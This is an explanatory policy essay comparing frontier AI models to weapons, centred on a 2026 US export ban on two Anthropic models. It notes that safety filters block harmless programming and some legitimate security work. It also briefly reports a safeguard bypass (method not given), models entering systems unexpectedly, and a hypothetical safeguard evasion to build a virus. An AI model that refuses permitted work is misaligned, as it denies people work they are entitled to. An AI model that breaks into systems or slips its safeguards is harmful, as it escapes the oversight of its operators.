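Smith's title question concerns ordinary users. He argues that AI could only advise a criminal when it was just a chatbot, but that agents can carry out the crime. He imagines a teenager who gets past an agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and find a laboratory to make a sample. Software could also crash cars or send false warnings to military units. Smith thinks agents will soon be more powerful than any gun, yet anyone may use an agent without a licence.

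He considers one good reason for this. People also kill with cars, which governments allow because the economy needs them. But he suspects the true reason is inexperience. Few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001, and nobody has yet used an AI agent for mass killing.

The comparison with cars supports more regulation than Smith takes from it. Governments register cars, license drivers and require insurance without classing cars as weapons. Someone could also intervene at several points in his virus story. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA make an attack harder whether or not the attacker has a model. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, but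 the same is true of safeguards on models.

Anthropic's answer is to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked its co-founder Jack Clark why a private company should be allowed to build something like a nuclear weapon for profit. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. He said society decides which products may be sold, and the company works with the government to take the others off the line. As an example, he cited Anthropic's tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, to find out what the company's models understood about nuclear technology.

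Clark's approach works well for nuclear knowledge, since few civilians need to know how to build a warhead, but poorly for software flaws, because defenders need the same ability as attackers. Clark's approach also works only while the safeguards stay in place.

### The case for limiting spread, and the general-purpose objection

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for treating advanced AI like nuclear material. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hatz (2025) summarises their plan in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The US would use AI to become more competitive, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and rely on deterrence to stop any state from seizing dominance with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses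 humans. Each state would know that its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed for the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

They would limit spread by securing the chips and the model weights and by building technical barriers to misuse. These measures depend on one another. Export controls on chips do little to stop a thief who copies finished weights, and a paying customer can still misuse a model through its normal interface even if its weights are well guarded.

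The usual objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy instead of doing a single job. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He said that nations rose and fell in the Industrial Revolution according to how quickly they industrialised, and that coal and steel became measures of power. *Engines of Power* criticises military theory for concentrating on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, although steam, electricity and the computer arguably changed war more. On this view, a model can matter more to an army than any weapon does, and its value depends mainly on how widely the army uses it. This supports the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI more than it supports banning others from having it.

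Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn develop the objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI, they write, is "not a weapon at all". They give three reasons why the nuclear model fails:

- Its uses are much wider. Less than a tenth of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, and the bomb has always dominated nuclear politics. Most AI applications will be commercial.
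- It has no input that a few countries can withhold from everyone else, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have got Nvidia chips into China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
- Its strategic value rises by degrees. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly worse model is slightly less useful.

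Horowitz and Kahn's argument from degrees is their most original, but it is awkward for them. If each improvement adds some advantage, a lead of a few months is worth something, and export controls can provide one. They accept this but object to the idea that controls could permanently restrict access to the technology. They also allow that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its owner a sudden and lasting advantage. When their article appeared in June 2025, they could still call it uncertain whether AI posed a real risk by helping people make weapons of mass destruction. For cyber attacks, that doubt has since weakened, as models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

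Because frontier models are general-purpose, every restriction on their spread also burdens hospitals, banks and schools. Some abilities may still be unsafe to release. In work that Hatz reviews, Scharre himself and Megan Lamberth suggest that arms control for AI should focus on specific military capabilities that states would want to limit and could verify.

### When the same ability defends and attacks

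Kapoor and Narayanan think that limiting spread is the wrong goal even for cyber operations. Fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have been finding flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers used them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that language models continue this pattern.

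They admit that the earlier transition was rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security staff. They propose strengthening these targets, since open models follow the best closed ones within months. They call this resilience and contrast it with a policy that fails completely once someone gets past its single barrier.

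They concede in their own essay that testing models before release, if officials do it well, could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is of little use against a state that is building its own model, but a hospital might need that long to install a patch. Whether the delay helps depends on how fast defenders work during it, and it is wasted if the restriction denies the model to defenders as well as attackers.

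### Comparing the properties

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI" as one thing. Chips, hosted models and open weights differ in the properties that make arms control and arms sales possible.

| Item | Discrete object | Copyable by the holder | Revocable after transfer | Verifiable by others | Civilian share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Yes | No, needs rare material and large plants | No, unless the owner keeps custody | Yes, by inspection and radiation measurements | None |
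| Fighter aircraft | Yes | No, needs an aerospace industry | Partly, by withholding parts and updates | Yes, by counting | None |
| Encryption software | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No | Nearly all |
| AI chip | Yes | No, needs an advanced factory | Hardly, though the seller can refuse replacements | Partly, since chips are small and easy to hide | Most |
| Hosted model | No, the user gets a service | Not directly, though outputs can train another model | Yes, at once | By the host, through its records | Most |
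| Open weights | No, a file | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No | Most |

A hosted model and an openly released one may have identical weights, but they differ on almost every property a government cares about. A model is easier to take back than any weapon if it is hosted, and harder if its weights are open.

A copy that the supplier installs on a customer's closed network falls between them. The customer can keep using it after a quarrel with the supplier, as an air force can keep flying a fighter after a quarrel with the country that built it, but the model will become outdated without the supplier's updates. A dishonest customer could also copy the model, which nobody can do with a fighter. Allies who want independence will therefore prefer this arrangement to hosted access, while suppliers who fear leaks will prefer hosted access.

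The table also shows how far each claim about weapons applies to models. State control of use is practical wherever the state can give orders to whoever runs the model. Limits on spread are practical for chips and for weights that a company keeps secret, but nearly impossible once the weights are public. Transfer on terms works best for hosted models, because the provider can enforce the terms through the service. Open weights need no transfer, because an ally can download them too.

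Ben Thompson's position looks odd in this light, because he wants the state to have the last word but also defends open-source models and chip sales to China. He argues that if all models were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power, and that the best defence against AI will be more AI. He also argues that China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. If the US cuts China off, China would lose less by destroying TSMC, and doing so would deny AI to everyone else. Both arguments may be right. But nobody would say that the best defence against nuclear weapons is to give them to everyone, so Thompson must think that models differ from bombs in how dangerous it is to let them spread.

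### Encryption on the munitions list

The US has treated mostly civilian software as a weapon once before, when it restricted exports of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the government listed strong encryption alongside tanks and missiles on the US Munitions List, the catalogue of arms that need a State Department licence for export. Officials argued that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications.

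Export controls on software proved hard to enforce. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover printed matter, and readers overseas could scan the pages. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that protesters wore the code of another encryption method on T-shirts.

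Companies sold weaker products to foreign customers. Exported web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, while American versions used 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. In 2015, after the export limits had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

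The controls weakened in stages. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision for a rehearing that never took place. Meanwhile, in November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail products after a technical review. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

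Open weights resemble encryption software in every column of the table, so encryption is their closest precedent. It suggests that the government would fail to keep a popular file inside the country, and that deliberately weakened export versions would leave allies and American users with lasting flaws. The 1996 transfer also set a pattern that the US followed in June 2026, when it restricted two frontier models through the Commerce Department.

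Frontier models differ from encryption software in other ways. One capable programmer could write an encryption program, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, so a government has to deal with a few large companies instead of thousands of hobbyists. A hosted model never has to leave its server. Bernstein's argument would also be harder to make for model weights, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Clinton's order already said that the government controlled encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any information it might contain. Encryption mainly protects its user, while an agent that finds flaws can also exploit them. The public benefited from strong encryption even when criminals had it too. Whether that holds for the best hacking models depends on how quickly defenders can fix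 the flaws the models find.

### What nuclear arms control can still teach

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. She argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not alike, contrary to what its critics often assume. People can learn from a nuclear policy that failed, or from finding that a successful one would not work for AI. Four of the lessons in the review are relevant to frontier models.

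**Rivals reject rules that preserve one country's lead.** In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, doubt that a comparable deal on AI is near, because the major powers have no shared idea of what stability would look like.

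Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite some of the tightest security in history. Toby Ord infers that an AI company with equally good security would still lose its main ideas to rivals, who would stay close behind. This counts against any policy that depends on American weights and methods staying secret for years.

Nuclear inspectors track uranium because they cannot track knowledge, and several scholars would track advanced chips for the same reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime that would build on existing export controls. An international agency would monitor how countries regulate their largest AI developers. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Sastry and colleagues, who support chip controls, also describe a problem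 with no nuclear parallel. If someone releases a model's weights, the people who download them don't need the chips that trained it.

Drawing on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Hickey recommends that states seeking limits on military AI design permitted and forbidden systems to look different. Inspectors can enforce a limit only if they can tell which systems it covers. No methods for verifying such limits are in use, but Baker is fairly optimistic about verification if treaties concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods in advance.

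*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that the nuclear arms race is a warning, because unrestrained competition in AI would speed up the spread of unsafe systems. This warning applies whether or not anyone can count or inspect models.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, is more pessimistic. Arms control has relied on outsiders being able to see tests, quantities or uses, which they can't do with software. Dumbacher compares technologies that do physical damage with those that work through information. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all have treaties. States have produced expert reports and voluntary measures for cyber operations, but have agreed on nothing for automation, which the military has used since the Second World War. The pattern has exceptions. The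 treaty on biological weapons has little enforcement, and Dumbacher lists only a political declaration for autonomous weapons, though they do physical damage. How easily a weapon can be counted seems to matter to arms control at least as much as how destructive it is.

The nuclear record supports controls on chips for frontier models, but suggests that secrecy will be of limited use. It offers little guidance on open weights. A comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes another difference that affects all of these issues: private companies lead the development of AI. The first nuclear negotiators did not need a supplier's permission to negotiate over the technology.

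### What the law of weapons covers

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a member state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar legal review of weapons. The reviewing lawyers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, whether a user can direct it at a military target, and whether a specific treaty bans it.

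These questions make little sense for a model alone. Nobody can say whether Claude or Gemini is indiscriminate without knowing what it is connected to and what it is allowed to do. If a manufacturer builds a model into a drone that chooses its own targets, the lawyers review the drone, including how the model behaves in it. They have no weapon to review when an officer uses the same model to summarise reports.

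Targeting software is harder to classify. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a lawyer could argue that a system such as Maven, which changes how a force finds and ranks its targets, is a new method. States disagree on this. Where a review does apply, frequent updates complicate it, because a new model can change how the whole system behaves. A force that replaced its models every month would have to repeat the legal work each time or show that the change made no legal difference.

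At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules specifically for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

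The talks concern weapon systems, not the models inside them. If a company sold the same model to a drone manufacturer and a law firm, the rules would apply only to the drone. The rules would not limit who may train or download a frontier model, or which allies may use one. They probably also wouldn't cover a model that recommends targets to an officer, unless the experts define autonomy more broadly than the Pentagon does.

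## How the US government restricted access to models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The ban lasted 18 days. The department imposed it under export law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, blueprints and software. That summer the White House also began asking companies to show it new models before release and to limit who could use them at first. Companies may refuse, but the June ban gave them a strong reason to comply.

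### Two control lists, with models on neither

The US has two main lists of export-controlled items. The State Department's Munitions List covers arms and other items designed for military use, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use items. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to this list in 1996. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

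If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, export regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

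In June 2026, frontier models were on neither the weapons list nor the dual-use list. They did not belong with tanks and missiles because companies build them for civilian customers, and the dual-use list had no entry for them. The Biden administration had tried to create one in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and model weights. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn said it expected enough of the rule to survive the change of president that companies should plan for it. But in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jenner & Block noted in *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the administration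 promised a replacement without explaining what form it would take. A year later, officials had no published rule for restricting a model.

Export law may still apply to a model's answers. Both sets of regulations cover information needed to make a listed item, whoever or whatever wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that the arms regulations would probably cover in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. Neither department had issued guidance on the question.

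### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

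At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. The department had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter was much broader, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

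Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

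The second ground matches a concern that Lutnick raised with Anthropic. He said military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. It is hard to see how this ground covers a user in Canada or Japan, though officials could argue that a ban on a few countries would be incomplete because users in friendly countries might pass a model's output to hostile ones. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The worldwide reach of the restrictions therefore rests mostly on the first ground, which is not tied to particular countries.

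Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither model still needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

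### How serious the bypass was

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it turned to export controls only after the company refused.

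Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the software flaws in question were minor and already known. It later tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have gotten everything the reported bypass offered from a Chinese model.

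Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this result, and its tests covered only the reported bypass. But Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, so outsiders have little evidence to compare with the company's account. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the original and improved safeguards and found both extremely strong. That finding is awkward for the department because the original safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

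Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

The ban also harmed security. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to restore access, citing international competition and the need to patch network vulnerabilities.

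### The directive applied to four people

| Person | Did the licence requirement apply? | Access between 26 and 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic in California | Yes | Mythos 5 only |
| Canadian employee of a US customer, working in Canada | Yes | None, unless the employer was a trusted partner for Mythos 5 |
| Officer in an allied country's forces | Yes | Probably none |
| American user in the United States | No | No Fable 5, and Mythos 5 only through a trusted partner |

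The legal case for restricting access is clearest for foreign engineers. Some Anthropic staff work directly with the weights, and giving a foreign person the weights probably counts as releasing technology under the deemed-export rule. But Rozenshtein points out that barring these employees could keep out the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A lasting ban would also make it very hard for American companies to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

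The Canadian employee would often face fewer restrictions under export law, since sending controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may not require a licence, but Lutnick made no exception for Canada. Foreign employees could also be affected without opening Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned American companies to look for internal tools and agents that sent prompts to the models in the background, because letting a foreign colleague use one might count as an export. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving only Americans, its customers would have had to sort their own staff by nationality.

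Allied officers counted as foreign persons, even if they were cleared to read American secrets. The 26 June exemption would have helped them only if they worked for a trusted partner, and the organisations Anthropic announced were all American.

The letter did not restrict Americans at home, but the American user lost access because of the way Anthropic had to comply. The position of Americans travelling abroad was less clear, because Lutnick also restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the country. Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos. Ten days before the letter, Trump had made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities.

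### Whether remote use is an export

The government's legal case is weakest on whether remote use of a hosted model counts as an export, which is doubtful because the user never receives the model itself.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might control: the models' weights, their dangerous outputs, and any access to the running models. Weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect few people besides staff. Dangerous outputs fit less well. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a listed item, which arguably includes attack code that a model writes. But Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves, and he did not identify any listed item that they would help someone make. If outputs were the concern, a ban on all access would be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's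 filters did not work. Lutnick appears to have chosen the third option and controlled any access to the running models.

BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it wrote that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

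The government could reply that a user can copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with much labor, but the deemed-export rule still expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that distillation should therefore not create a deemed export either. The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule applies only there.

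In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

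Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the regulations do not cover software that is already widely available. Although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, it fits this exclusion badly because nobody could download it. The government also faces a difficulty, because it must argue that answering a foreigner's prompt releases the model but answering the public's prompts does not publish it.

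It is unclear whether other laws would have worked better. The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the emergency powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on the dual-use list. The control would set technical thresholds for every developer, so OpenAI and Google would know in advance whether their next model needed a licence.

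### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the directive, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models' outputs were informational materials.

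Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export, so the Commerce Department can make the same argument again. Short bans are hard to challenge because they may end before a court rules. A developer losing customers every day will usually restore access to its model faster by negotiating.

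### Government access before release

The administration had announced a gentler policy ten days before the letter. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

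Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the government's access period comes before the partners' early access, and general release usually comes after both. The Pentagon could use early access to begin security checks sooner, since its own 30-day target starts at public release. But Trump set up the framework to assess hacking ability and strengthen cyber defences, and any wider government use would depend on the terms agreed with the developer.

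Trump also wrote that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Lutnick's letter did not technically contradict this, because he relied on export law instead of the order. The difference may not have mattered much to a company deciding whether to cooperate.

OpenAI was the first to face that decision in public. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the ban on Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and it had told the government who they were. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release, which it described as a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says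 Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. The restriction had lasted about 12 days.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release it, and in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities worry the government most. But they could publish the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to appeal, without revealing anything about the tests.

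### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

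The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on these:

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
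| A compliance review by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google and Meta had found this fault in their models during the summer's tests. But the accord sets no date for finishing the audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), so a company can keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December. The board review is only an aim. The accord is non-binding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

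The Pentagon's Emil Michael is one of the task force's vice chairs. In October, after the signing but before the deadlines, he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he told The Information, "You can't give models the control over humans."

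Michael's threat makes the commitments less voluntary for the companies that signed. It also fits poorly with the purpose of export law, which is to keep dangerous items from particular people and places. If an official withheld a licence because a company was generally uncooperative, a court might well ask what that had to do with exports. But the end of the Legion suit left the companies with no ruling to rely on.

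### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration argues that it had to act quickly without building a bureaucracy. Trump writes in the June order that advanced AI creates new security risks and that his government refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Requests and company-specific letters serve both aims. They leave most of the industry alone, and officials can withdraw them in days. A licensing statute might have taken Congress years to pass and would probably have covered many harmless models.

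Critics respond that the government has created a licensing system without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice created involuntary preapproval, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, reached the same conclusion. Critics could also point to Lutnick's statement when he lifted the ban that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than a month earlier, Trump had said that preclearance was not required.

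The evidence supports the charge for those two releases. Anthropic legally needed a licence, and OpenAI waited for clearance although no law required it to. It is less clear whether later models needed the same permission, because the relevant framework is secret.

Some critics also suspect that hostility toward Anthropic motivated the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials, given their long feud with the company. Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. Officials sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas they gave Anthropic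 an order after its model was already out. The difference may reflect hostility, or officials may have learned from the first case.

Almost none of these critics object to the government having the power to restrict models. Anthropic wrote on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It warns that without such rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

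Secrecy also makes planning difficult for other governments. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that nobody outside the process can say whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

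## How allies get access to American models

An allied government can get access to an American frontier model in five ways. It can buy the public version, join a company's trusted access programme, test a model as an official evaluator, use a model under an alliance body's contract, or join a military system that already contains one. In most cases the company chooses its users and the US government can overrule it.

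| Route | Who approves | What the ally receives | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial access | The company | Hosted use of the public version, with all its safeguards | The company, or the Commerce Department by requiring a licence |
| Trusted access programme | The company, sometimes together with the US government | Hosted use with fewer refusals for security work | The company or the Commerce Department |
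| Evaluation | The company, which the White House wants to wait for a US review | Use for testing, often before release | The company, since it takes part voluntarily |
| Contract with an alliance body | The alliance body and the company | Hosted use for the body's staff | Either party under the contract, or the Commerce Department |
| Shared US system | The buyer and the system's supplier | A model inside a larger program | The system's supplier, the model's developer or the Commerce Department |

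No public report describes an American company giving an ally the weights of a closed model.

### What trusted access adds

Ordinary customers get the public model, which is good enough for staff papers but often refuses security work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it diverted some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An Anthropic product manager admitted that the filter would also catch some legitimate security work.

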